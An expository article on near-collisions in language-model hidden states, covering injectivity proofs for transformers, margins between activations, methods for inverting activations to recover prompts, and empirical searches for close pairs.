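# Near-Collisions: Different Token Strings That Produce Almost the Same Activations in a Language Model

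## Tokens, hidden states and the search for a matching input

A near-collision is a pair of different inputs for which a language model computes almost the same internal vectors. Near-collisions matter mostly to people who have a vector from inside a model and want to recover the text that produced it. Their searches normally accept an approximate match because computers store these vectors with limited precision. With an approximate match, the text they find may not be the original input. Proofs from 2025 show that, for almost every model of the usual kind, different inputs never produce exactly the same vectors, but the proofs don't establish how close those vectors can be.

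### One prompt, many vectors

The model is usually a decoder-only transformer, which processes text from left to right and predicts the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models.

A tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments on this subject, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The prompt "The cat sat" becomes the tokens "The", " cat" and " sat", the last two with their leading spaces. The tokens in order make up the token string. Two token strings are different if they differ at any position or in length, even if they are two ways of cutting up the same text.

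The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers fixed during training. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The model also needs information about word order, which some models supply by adding a second vector to the embedding. The three vectors pass through the model's 32 layers, each of which has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes scores against the positions it may draw on, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's vector. The second part is a small feed-forward network that transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Three tokens and 32 layers produce 96 hidden states, so a three-word prompt becomes nearly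 400,000 numbers.

Attention in a decoder is causal, meaning that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The decoder sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, which becomes zero when the scores are converted to weights (*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026). At " cat", the weights might be 0.4 on "The" and 0.6 on " cat", but the weight on " sat" is always zero.

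Adding layers doesn't let a later token affect an earlier position. The second-layer state at " cat" depends on the first-layer states at "The" and " cat", neither of which depends on " sat", and the same reasoning applies through all 32 layers. So the state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. If " ran" replaces " sat", the states at the first two positions stay the same in every layer (in exact arithmetic). This shouldn't count as a collision, since the two strings are identical up to that point. Only the final position's state can depend on the whole prompt, which is one reason why von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, compares prompts by their last-token states.

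### Running the model backwards

The inverse task is to find a token string that reproduces one or more target hidden states. The searcher usually has the model's weights and can run any candidate string through the model to compare its hidden states with the target. Checking one candidate takes little compute, but finding a match takes a lot because there are so many possible strings. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary allows about two quadrillion strings of three tokens.

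The search depends heavily on which hidden states the target includes, and exact recovery has so far used targets with much more information than a single vector. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, work with GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and assume that the searcher has the last-layer state at every position. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) also assume one state per position for their recovery algorithm. Their theorem implies that the last-token state alone would be enough in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

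Privacy researchers want to know how much private text a model's activations and outputs can reveal. A phone may run the early layers of a model and send the resulting activations to a server, or a retrieval system may store the hidden states of confidential documents for reuse. Słowikowski and Majewski point out that operators of such systems tend to treat these vectors as unreadable, and that the text is not private if someone can recover it from them. Morris, Zhao and colleagues, in *Language Model Inversion*, studied a related leak, in which the attacker has only the model's probabilities for the next token. They trained a second model to guess the prompt from those probabilities, and for Llama-2 7B it recovered 27% of test prompts exactly and many of the others approximately.

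Interpretability researchers use the same task for a different purpose, to work out what a model's internal vectors represent. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, start from the idea that an activation encodes whatever its matching inputs have in common. If every sentence with John as its subject gives nearly the same vector, and sentences about other people do not, then the vector encodes that the subject is John. *InversionView* trains a decoder to propose inputs, runs each one through the original model, and keeps those whose activation falls within a chosen distance of the target. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) likewise trains a model to turn a last-token state into text. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, first train a model to reproduce the passages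 behind given activations. They then reward it for how well its text activates a given direction, whether or not that text resembles any source passage.

A different string with a similar activation is thus a wrong answer when the goal is to recover a prompt, but it is the evidence Huang and colleagues were looking for. Applying results from one group to the other therefore requires some care.

### Two ways of searching

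The direct approach is to guess a whole string and improve it. The search runs the string through the model, measures the mismatch with the target and changes some tokens. Tokens are discrete, so it can't shift " cat" slightly towards " dog". But embeddings are continuous, so the search can compute a gradient, which shows how the mismatch would change if any one number in an embedding changed slightly. It can use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, test them with forward passes, keep the best and repeat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), one of the baselines that De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran, works this way. HardPrompts, which Nikolaou and colleagues adapted for comparison, instead updates continuous vectors and repeatedly rounds them to the nearest real tokens.

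Both methods are limited because a gradient approximates the effect of a small change, and replacing one token with another is a large one. The token positions also interact. When the target is the last-token state, choosing the right first token may not visibly improve the match while the second token is still wrong.

The other family recovers the prompt one position at a time, which is possible because of causal attention. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate it with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the true prompt "a b". The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so the searcher runs a, b and c separately and finds that a reproduces the first target state. The searcher then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and finds that "a b" reproduces the second. For three tokens of Llama-3.1-8B, this takes at most about 385,000 trials, compared with two quadrillion for a search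 over whole strings. However, the searcher needs a target state for every position.

Even 128,000 trials per position is slow, so practical versions, such as Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT, use gradients to decide which tokens to try first. Słowikowski and Majewski replace the unknown token's embedding with a proxy vector and adjust it until the model's output at that position matches the target. They then run the nearest real tokens through the model and commit the first one that reproduces the target within a tolerance. If none does, they commit the nearest token anyway. They call the mismatch between the committed token's output and the target the discrete loss, and the proxy vector's mismatch the continuous loss.

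### Three measures of distance

All of these methods need a measure of the distance between two states, and three measures are common. Suppose the target state is (1, 2, 2) and two candidate strings produce the states (2, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 4).

| Measure | Calculation | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | square root of the sum of squared differences | 1.41 | 3 |
| Mean squared error | sum of squared differences, divided by how many numbers the vector has | 0.67 | 3 |
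| Cosine similarity | sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths | 0.89 | 1 |

For the first candidate, the differences are 1, 0 and −1, and their squares sum to 2. The candidate and the target both have length 3, and the products of their corresponding entries sum to 8, so their cosine similarity is 8/9. The second candidate points in exactly the same direction as the target but is twice as long. Its cosine similarity is therefore 1, a perfect match, although it is further from the target than the first candidate by the other two measures.

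The choice of distance measure can determine whether a candidate counts as a match. Huang and colleagues use Euclidean distance divided by the target vector's length in one case study and one minus the cosine similarity in another, both with a cut-off of 0.1. The candidate (2, 4, 4) would fail the first test, with a value of 1, and pass the second, with a value of 0.

Mean squared error is the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of entries, so it can't be compared directly with a Euclidean distance and looks very small for long vectors. Słowikowski and Majewski stop adjusting the proxy when its mean squared error falls below 0.0001. For GPT-2 small, whose states have 768 numbers, this threshold corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.28.

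High cosines can mislead in the same way. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.87 between the target activation and the activation of the best of 64 generated texts, after subtracting the mean activation from both. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.87, the distance between them is about half that length. The texts may well be informative about the target activation, but their activations are too far from it to count as near-collisions.

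### Near-collisions, failed searches and continuous matches

An exact collision occurs when two different token strings produce identical hidden states, normally compared at the last token and in the same layer. In the proofs, identical means equal as real numbers. Actual activations have finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes in building on the theorem, so experimenters have to choose a substitute for real-number equality. Von Strauss counts two states as colliding if they are identical bit for bit in memory. Nikolaou and colleagues declare a "practical collision" when every coordinate agrees to within a tiny numerical tolerance, though strictly speaking this is a near-collision.

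A near-collision is two different token strings whose hidden states are closer together than a stated tolerance. The term means little without that tolerance, because any two strings would qualify if it were loose enough. Von Strauss reports results for tolerances of 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.01 in Euclidean distance.

Suppose that "The cat sat" produced the target (1, 2, 2), that the searcher accepts any state within 0.001 of it, and that the search returns "The dog ran". This error could have happened in three ways.

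(a) The model gives (1.0002, 2, 2) when run on "The dog ran". This is a true near-collision between two real strings. It is a property of the model, so a better optimiser would not remove it. To tell the strings apart, the searcher needs more target states or, if numerical noise allows it, a tighter tolerance.

(b) The model gives (2, 2, 1), at a distance of 1.41, and this was the best string the search found. The search has failed, because "The cat sat" reproduces the target and the search never found it. The distinction between this case and the first depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2, the same string would count as a near-collision.

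(c) The search adjusted proxy vectors until they gave (1.0002, 2, 2), but the nearest real tokens, "The dog ran", give (2, 2, 1), so the continuous input matches and the string does not. This can happen because the embeddings of a vocabulary are isolated points, and almost all the space around them corresponds to no token. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), which is mainly about vision models, observes that a whole class of inputs generally matches a given target, and that the optimiser's starting point and path determine which one it finds. The injectivity theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only token strings. Słowikowski and Majewski found such cases in GPT-2 small, at positions where the proxy converged but the algorithm then committed to the wrong token.

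To tell the cases apart, the searcher runs the returned tokens through the model and measures the distance again. If the distance is small, the tokens are either the true string or a near-collision. If it is large, the searcher can check the recorded continuous loss to see whether a proxy vector had matched.

Skipping that step can lead to the wrong conclusion about a model. In *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, Badger (2024) optimised continuous embeddings for 500 steps to match a hidden layer and then converted them to tokens. For small transformers, most of the tokens were wrong, and he concluded that the hidden layers did not contain enough information to identify the input. However, his convergence check applies to the continuous embeddings, so a run can pass it and still yield wrong tokens. Such a run is an instance of (c) and is not evidence that two real strings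 share a state. Nikolaou and colleagues later recovered whole prompts exactly from the hidden states of a transformer.

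## What the injectivity proof guarantees and what it leaves open

In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer is injective, meaning that any two different token strings that fit in the model produce different last-token states in the final layer. The result holds for a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, whose starting weights are drawn at random and then trained for any finite number of gradient descent steps.

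The probability here is over the random starting weights, not the prompts, so a typical model has no colliding pairs at all. "Probability one" is slightly weaker than "certain". Weights that cause collisions exist, but the probability of drawing them is zero, just as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 could be exactly 0.5 but has probability zero of being so.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) had already proved that, in untrained models, strings that differ at some position have different states at that position. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee different states at the last token. The states for "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" would have to differ at position 2 but could still coincide at " sat".

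### Why collisions need exceptional weights

The proof fixes two strings, s and s′, and varies the weights. Write θ for all the weights together and r(s; θ) for the last-token state of s. The squared distance between the two states is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and the strings collide exactly when h(θ) = 0.

The first step is to show that h is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series in the weights. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions, and quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer is built almost entirely from such functions. Its matrix multiplications are polynomials, and attention divides exponentials by a positive sum. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, divides by the square root of a variance plus a small positive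 constant. The feed-forward network applies a real-analytic function such as GELU.

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b, and gives "cat" the state a and "dog" the state ab. The squared distance between the two states is h = a²(1 − b)², which is zero only if a = 0 or b = 1. These are two lines in the plane of possible weights, and a random point in the plane has probability zero of being on either line.

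A function that is not real-analytic can be zero on half of its domain without being zero everywhere. ReLU, an older activation function, is one example, since it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

### Separating each pair once

The proof still has to show that h is not zero everywhere, because if it were, s and s′ would collide whatever the weights. One setting of the weights that separates the two strings is enough, and Nikolaou and colleagues build one by hand. It doesn't need to resemble a trained model.

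Suppose first that the strings end in different tokens. If every weight in the layers is zero, each layer adds an output of zero to its input, so the embeddings pass through unchanged. The last state is then the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and giving the two final tokens different embeddings separates the strings. If the strings have different lengths, giving their final positions different vectors also separates them.

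The harder case is a pair such as "The cat sat" and "The dog sat", which have the same length and the same last token, so the last position has to pick up the difference through attention. The construction gives " cat" and " sat" an embedding in some direction e, gives " dog" an embedding of zero, and marks position 2 with a position vector in another direction. One attention head in the first layer is set so that the last position puts nearly all its weight on position 2 and copies the amount of e there, which is nonzero for " cat" and zero for " dog". The remaining layers are set to zero, so this difference reaches the end of the model. The theorem requires states with at least four coordinates because the construction uses three directions at right angles to one another and to the vector of all ones.

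The construction as printed has a small gap. For the strings "The cat sat" and "The sat sat", the tokens at position 2 both receive the embedding e, so the head copies the same amount from each. Swapping the roles of the two strings fixes this, because " sat" then has the embedding e and " cat" has the embedding zero.

So for each pair, h is zero only on a set of measure zero, and random weights fall outside that set with probability one. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero, and random weights produce no collisions with probability one.

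### Why training does not create collisions

Trained weights are no longer a random draw, and gradient descent might conceivably steer them towards a collision. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the prediction error and η is the step size. The risk is that a step could map a region of positive volume into the zero-volume set of weights where collisions occur.

Near any θ, a step multiplies small volumes by the absolute value of det(I − ηH), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. This determinant is again a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is zero everywhere or almost nowhere, and finding one non-zero value rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues evaluate it with all weights at zero. The eigenvalues of H there are ‖w‖, −‖w‖ and 0, where w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution.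 The determinant is therefore (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d for states with d coordinates. Since ‖w‖ is less than 1, it is positive for every step size below 1, which is why the theorem restricts step sizes to that range.

Outside a set of measure zero, a gradient step can therefore stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot flatten it. This means that the starting weights from which a step would lead to a collision form a set of measure zero. The same reasoning applies to each later step and to training on batches of examples in any order. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches a small modification that extends the theorem from hidden states to the model's probabilities for the next token.

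### Earlier layers

Injectivity at the final layer does not guarantee that different strings have different last-token states at earlier layers. The final state also depends on information that later layers take from other positions, so two strings could share a last-token state halfway through the model and still differ at the end. Someone searching for the string behind a layer 10 state therefore needs an injectivity result that covers layer 10.

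In November 2025, von Strauss studied, for each layer, the set of weight settings at which at least two strings collide. He proves that either some pair collides at every weight setting, or the colliding settings form a closed set of measure zero. In the second case the injective settings are open and dense, so a sufficiently small change to the weights of an injective model leaves it injective, and an arbitrarily small change can make a model with collisions injective.

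The result does not determine which of the two cases applies to a given architecture. Establishing that again requires a separating example for each pair. The construction by Nikolaou and colleagues works for every layer because the difference appears in the first layer and later layers preserve it. Von Strauss also extends the argument about training to Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, provided that it operates on real numbers with smooth updates.

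### Conditions and exceptions

| Condition | Role in the proof | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-analytic activation function | makes h zero everywhere or almost nowhere | ReLU |
| At least four coordinates and one attention head per layer | lets the separating example work | no practical language model |
| A learned vector for each position | separates strings of different lengths and marks positions | rotary position encoding |
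| Random starting weights with a probability density | avoids sets of measure zero | weights copied or set by hand |
| Smooth training steps | keep the weights off the collision set | clipping, projection and low-precision updates |
| Real-number arithmetic | underlies every step | all actual computers |

Nikolaou and colleagues describe two ways to build a collision deliberately. If two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves the activations in every layer unchanged. If two positions have the same position vector, someone can tune the remaining weights so that strings differing only at those positions collide. Random initialisation and ordinary training produce such coincidences with probability zero. Identical embeddings could still occur by accident, for example if a developer adds several new tokens to a vocabulary, gives them all the same starting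 embedding and never trains them.

The condition on position vectors matters because injectivity can fail without it. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, but Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys that determine the attention scores but not the values that attention averages. If such a model reads the string " cat cat", attention at the second position averages two identical values with weights that sum to one, so its output is the same as at the first position. This happens in every layer, so " cat" and " cat cat" have the same last-token state whatever the model's weights.

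This is an exact collision, so the model falls under the first of von Strauss's two cases for any set of strings that includes this pair. Many models avoid the collision by placing a fixed start token before every prompt. The last position then also attends to the start token, whose share of the attention can depend on how many copies of " cat" follow. With equal attention to every position, for instance, the start token gets half the weight for one copy and a third for two. Someone inverting a model with rotary encoding should therefore check whether the tokenizer added a start token. A search with one target state per position avoids the problem with or without a start token, because the number of states reveals the length.

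Actual training also departs from the proof's conditions. Von Strauss notes that clipping, which caps large gradients or weights, and low-precision updates can flatten regions of the weight space. He leaves open whether injectivity holds under such training.

### Objections to the theorem

The theorem is about the vector from which a model computes its answer, not the text it generates. Much of the public criticism missed this distinction. In a blog commentary on Nikolaou and colleagues, Lozeve recalls that thousands of people on X posted ChatGPT screenshots "disproving" the theorem. A common objection was that many prompts lead to the same answer, such as any prompt that ends by asking for a yes or a no. This is true, but two different vectors can both make "yes" the most likely next token. Nikolaou and colleagues tested prompts of this kind, including thousands of different passages followed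 by the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, and the last-token vectors stayed distinct.

A better objection is that many parts of a transformer are not injective. Layer normalisation, for example, gives nearly the same output for a vector and twice that vector. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that they study a function on token strings, and that a function can give the same output for some inputs but different outputs for every member of a particular finite set. Squaring is not injective on the real numbers, since 2 and −2 both give 4, but it is injective on {1, 2, 3}.

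Lozeve's commentary also argues that models with ReLU or quantisation (rounding to a small set of values) will not be injective. That goes too far, because a model the proof doesn't cover may still be injective. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 widely used models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that all of them use real-analytic activation functions.

Rounding is harder to address because it affects the weights as well as the activations. The theorem rules out collisions for all weight settings except a set of measure zero. But a computer can store only finitely many weight settings, and any finite set has measure zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly rule out collisions for any stored model. It seems implausible that the storable settings happen to be the exceptional ones, but the proof doesn't show that they aren't.

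Rounding can also merge activations that differ as real numbers. Von Strauss saw this happen for a modest number of prompts when he rounded activations to 4 bits, but not at 8 bits or in full precision.

Experiments therefore have to supply some of the evidence, and Lozeve has doubts about those too. He calls the collision threshold of 0.000001 somewhat arbitrary and points out that the search for collisions was not truly exhaustive. Nikolaou and colleagues say a complete search is impossible. For a Gemma model with a large vocabulary, single-token prompts alone form over 34 billion pairs. They instead took ten prompts whose states were unusually close to another prompt's and tried every possible next token after each. This is a reasonable stress test, but it covers a tiny fraction of the strings the theorem applies to.

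### The margin

Even where the theorem applies in full, it leaves out the quantity that an approximate search needs most. The margin of a set of strings is the smallest distance between the states of any two different strings in it:

m = min ‖r(s) − r(s′)‖, over all s ≠ s′ in the set.

If the model is injective, all these distances are positive. There are finitely many of them, so the smallest, m, is positive too. But the theorem gives no positive lower bound on m, so it is consistent with m = 10^−50 as well as m = 10.

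Values can be very close together without colliding. For example, 1,000 numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 are all different with probability one, but the expected gap between the closest two is about one millionth. For n numbers, the expected smallest gap is 1/(n² − 1), so drawing ten times as many makes it about a hundred times smaller.

The method of proof can't easily supply a lower bound on the distance between two strings' activations. It covers all pairs at once because each pair collides with probability zero, and these zeros sum to zero. But the probability that a pair comes within some small distance is positive, and GPT-2 small has about 2^31983 pairs of strings at its full length, so the sum of these probabilities need not be small even if each one is.

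Injectivity also implies nothing about vectors that no string produces, including many that researchers create by altering a model's activations.

### The half-margin rule

The margin m determines how much error a search can tolerate. Suppose the true string is s, and the observed target is the state of s plus a disturbance shorter than m/2, which might come from rounding or from noise added to protect the text. The state of any other string is at least m away from the state of s, so by the triangle inequality it is more than m/2 from the target. The state of s is less than m/2 from the target. The true string is therefore the closest one, and a search that accepts only candidates within m/2 of the target cannot accept a wrong one.

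A larger disturbance can make recovery fail. Suppose the two closest states are at 0 and 1 on a line, so that m = 1, and the true string's state is at 0. A disturbance of 0.4 towards the other state leaves the target closer to 0, but a disturbance of 0.6 leaves it closer to 1, so the nearest string is wrong. A disturbance of 0.6 in the opposite direction would still leave the target closer to 0. Recovery may therefore succeed when the disturbance exceeds half the margin, but it is not guaranteed.

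The rule assumes that the searcher computes the candidates' states exactly. If those states contain errors as large as the target's, the true string's state can appear up to twice the length of one error away from the target, and a wrong string's state can appear closer than it is by up to the same amount. Each error must then be shorter than a quarter of the margin.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove a version of the half-margin rule for SIPIT, their position-by-position search. It uses a local margin, the smallest distance between the states that different next tokens produce after the same, correct prefix. This is a minimum over fewer pairs of strings than the margin for all strings of that length, so it is at least as large. For GPT-2 small, the local margin can also be measured by running all 50,257 possible next tokens and comparing about 1.26 billion pairs of states. The same exhaustive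 comparison is infeasible for all strings of 1,024 tokens.

This qualifies one of the paper's broader conclusions, that missing information is not the reason a probe or an inversion method fails. The conclusion is correct in real-number arithmetic. But if two states are closer together than the disturbance in the target, no method can reliably tell from that target which string produced it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave inversion under noise and quantisation to further work.

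### Counting the strings

The theorem gives no lower bound on the margin, but a counting argument gives upper bounds, which are very small for long strings. GPT-2 small, for example, has states with 768 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it accepts up to 1,024 tokens.

The first argument concerns storage. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues stress in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that transformers operate on a finite number of bits. At 16 bits per coordinate, a last-token state takes 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits and has at most 2^12288 possible values. Choosing one token from 50,257 takes about 15.6 bits, so there are about 2^15992 strings of 1,024 tokens. Because there are more strings than values, some strings must share exactly the same state. The strings start to outnumber the values at a length of about 787 tokens.

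This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns real numbers. The result also depends on the number format. With 32 bits per coordinate, possible prompts don't outnumber possible activation vectors until about 1,574 tokens. GPT-2 doesn't accept prompts that long, so limited precision alone no longer guarantees a collision. Llama-3.1-8B in a 16-bit format can represent more activation vectors, but possible prompts still outnumber them at about 3,860 tokens, and the model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long.

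The second argument, about packing, applies even in real-number arithmetic. Let R be the radius of a ball that contains the states of all N strings of a given length, and let m be their margin. Draw a small ball of radius m/2 around each state. The small balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + m/2. In 768 dimensions, volume grows with the 768th power of the radius, so

N × (m/2)^768 ≤ (R + m/2)^768

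which rearranges to

m ≤ 2R / (N^(1/768) − 1).

For 1,024 tokens, N^(1/768) is about 1.85 million, so at least two states lie within about a millionth of R of each other, where R is the radius of the ball that contains all the states. For 20 tokens, the formula gives a limit of about 6R, which is uninformative because no two points in the ball can be more than 2R apart. The limit falls below 2R at about 50 tokens.

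| Tokens in the string | Possible strings | More strings than 16-bit states? | Packing limit on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2^312 | no | none |
| 100 | 2^1562 | no | 0.65 R |
| 500 | 2^7809 | no | 0.0017 R |
| 787 | 2^12291 | yes | 0.00003 R |
| 1,024 | 2^15992 | yes | 0.000001 R |

Neither argument identifies which strings come close, and nearly all the strings they count are gibberish. Natural text is far more predictable. If it carries 5 bits of information per token, equivalent to a choice among 32 equally likely options, there would be roughly 2^5120 typical texts of 1,024 tokens. That is far fewer than the 2^12288 available values, so no two of these texts would have to share a value. The packing limit for them would be about 2% of the radius, which is far from a collision.

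The arguments also do not show that natural prompts are well separated. Both allow the states to spread through all the available space, but a model may crowd them into a small part of it. The limits in the table are the best that any model of this size could achieve, and an actual model may do much worse.

With a target state at every position, the strings never outnumber the possible values. For 1,024 tokens, the states of GPT-2 small together take up about 12.6 million bits, while specifying the string takes about 16,000, and both numbers grow in proportion to the length. At each position, a search that has the correct prefix needs to distinguish only 50,257 candidates, and the packing formula places no useful limit on how far apart so few points can be in 768 dimensions.

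## Measuring how close different prompts come

The proofs give no lower bound on the margin, so researchers estimate it by running many prompts through a model and measuring the distances between the resulting states. The closest pairs they have found in ordinary text are nearly identical strings. Theory and smaller experiments suggest a few other kinds of close pair, which a random sample of text would rarely contain.

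### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts. This decides which close pairs can turn up at all. Von Strauss cut film reviews and web texts to a fixed number of tokens, so none of his samples can contain both a prompt and the same prompt with an extra newline. As it turns out, many of the closest known pairs are of exactly this kind.
2. Convert the texts to tokens, cut them to length and only then remove duplicates. Two different articles may begin with the same 16 tokens, and after cutting they are one token string. Their distance of zero would look like a collision.
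3. Run each string through the model without padding and save the last-token state. With padding, the final position may hold a filler token instead of the end of the prompt.
4. Find each state's nearest neighbour. For 100,000 prompts this means about 5 billion comparisons per layer, which is feasible without approximation.
5. Decode the closest pairs and read them.

Rounding error can distort the distances computed in the fourth step. The fast way to compute many distances at once uses the identity ‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y, which subtracts large, nearly equal numbers when x and y are close. For states with norm 100 in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can hide distances below roughly 0.03. It is safer to use the identity to shortlist pairs and then subtract the shortlisted vectors directly.

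Von Strauss reports the first percentile of the nearest-neighbour distances because the minimum is sensitive to outliers and numerical noise. The first percentile is reasonable for comparing models, but it overstates the margin, since about 1,000 prompts in a sample of 100,000 have a neighbour closer than that. Choosing a safe tolerance therefore requires looking at the minimum as well.

### The collision searches

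Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, Python code and the text collections C4 and The Pile. None of the roughly 5 billion pairs collided in any layer of any model they tested. In the final layer, the closest pair was 0.62 apart for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.27 for Mistral-7B.

The paper reports these minima inconsistently. In its comparison with quantised models, the minima for the unquantised versions are 1.27 for Llama and 1.14 for Mistral. A factor-of-two discrepancy matters when setting a tolerance, so it would be better to repeat the measurement than to copy either number.

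For their other search, which extended ten unusually close prompts by one token, they report more than 343 billion pairs per model. This figure seems to describe Gemma alone. A set of n strings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so extending one prompt by each of Gemma's 262,144 tokens gives 34.36 billion pairs, and doing so for ten prompts gives 343.6 billion. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens give only 12.6 billion for ten prompts. The figure also seems to leave out pairs whose strings extend different prompts, which would have raised Gemma's total to about 3.4 trillion.

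The omitted pairs include the harder case from the injectivity proof, in which two different prefixes end in the same token and only attention can carry the difference to the last position. The search therefore provides little evidence about that case.

It does measure the local margin for ten prefixes. In a smaller test on GPT-2 small, Nikolaou and colleagues tried 1,000 next tokens after each of 100 prompts. On average, the two closest final-layer states for a prompt were 4.6 apart. The full vocabulary contains about 2,500 times as many token pairs, so its closest pair is probably closer.

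All these samples are tiny compared with the space of possible prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, and the main sample contained 10^5 prompts. Finding no collisions in 5 billion pairs suggests that fewer than about one in a billion pairs of such texts collide. But the 20-token strings form more than 10^187 pairs, so even if only one in a billion billion were a near-collision, there would be more than 10^169 near-collisions.

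### Trailing newlines

Nikolaou and colleagues found that the closest pairs for Llama and Mistral were almost identical snippets of Python code. Most pairs differed only by one or more newlines at the end. In one Llama pair, both prompts end with the same comments from a documentation website's settings file, but one adds several newlines. Their final-layer states are 1.27 apart. The states for a Mistral pair that differs by a single newline are 1.15 apart. No pair with clearly different content came comparably close.

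The paper doesn't explain why newlines have so little effect, but a likely reason is that the model uses the final state to predict the next token. After a comment in a settings file, much the same text is likely to follow whether or not there is another blank line. The two prompts also share all their earlier tokens, so attention operates on almost the same inputs.

### Repeating the last token

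If a prompt already ends in a newline, adding another repeats its last token. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that, under certain assumptions, this kind of repetition produces near-collisions. As a string gets longer, its final state becomes arbitrarily close to that of the same string with one more copy of its last token, though the two states are not necessarily identical.

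The effect comes from averaging. Suppose that the last position attends equally to N tokens, that each token contributes a single number, and that the average of these numbers is A. Adding another copy of the last token, which contributes b, moves the average by

(b − A) / (N + 1).

The change shrinks as N grows. It shrinks much faster if the prompt is a long run of the same token, because A then also approaches b. For example, suppose a prompt has ten instruction tokens that contribute 0, followed by a run of ones that contribute 1 each. The table compares this prompt with one whose tokens vary but whose contributions always average 0.5.

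| Tokens in the prompt | Change after a run of ones | Change after varied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.0027 | 0.0082 |
| 110 | 0.0008 | 0.0045 |
| 510 | 0.00004 | 0.0010 |

The extreme case is the exact collision between " cat" and " cat cat" in a model with rotary encoding and no start token, where A equals b and the average does not change.

Real models do not attend equally to every token, but the same reasoning holds as long as the attention scores stay within a fixed range, because no single token can then keep a fixed share of the attention as the prompt grows. The last position's own embedding does not separate the strings either, because both end in the same token.

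Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a sequence. With about 50 repeated digits, adding one more changed the final state by close to the limit of the number format's precision. With varied digits, the difference shrank more slowly, as expected from the averaging argument. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Their measure is based on the largest difference in any coordinate, which can be much smaller than the Euclidean distance, so these results can't be compared directly with the 1.27 for trailing newlines.

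They also report that when they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. This fits their theory but is weaker evidence, because a model can give a wrong answer even when its internal states for the two prompts are far apart.

The proof assumes that information about position fades to zero with distance and does not enter the values that attention averages. Rotary encoding keeps position out of the values, but Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that positional information does not fade to zero in standard language models. The measurements on Gemma are therefore better evidence about actual models than the theorem is.

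### Small edits in long prompts

Pasten and colleagues prove a broader result without those assumptions. The result covers two strings of the same length with the same last token. For any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ such that, if the strings differ in at most that fraction of their positions, the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. The value of δ depends on the model and on ε but not on the strings' length. The proof shows that the last-token states stay close after every layer, so the result applies to hidden states too.

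If attention and the other parts of the model are continuous, and positional information stays within fixed bounds, each token's share of the attention is at most a constant divided by the number of tokens. Changing one token in a thousand-token prompt therefore has little direct effect on the last position.

The indirect effects are harder to bound. Changing the first token can greatly alter the states at the next few positions, which have little else to attend to, and later layers can pass those differences on. Pasten and colleagues show that the strongly affected positions make up only a small fraction of a long prompt, so their combined influence on the last position stays small in the next layer. The same argument applies to each later layer.

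The theorem does not give a value for δ, which limits its use. For a model that accepts at most 1,024 tokens, δ might be below 1/1,024, in which case no two different prompts would be similar enough for the theorem to apply. Experiments are needed to determine whether small edits produce near-collisions at realistic prompt lengths.

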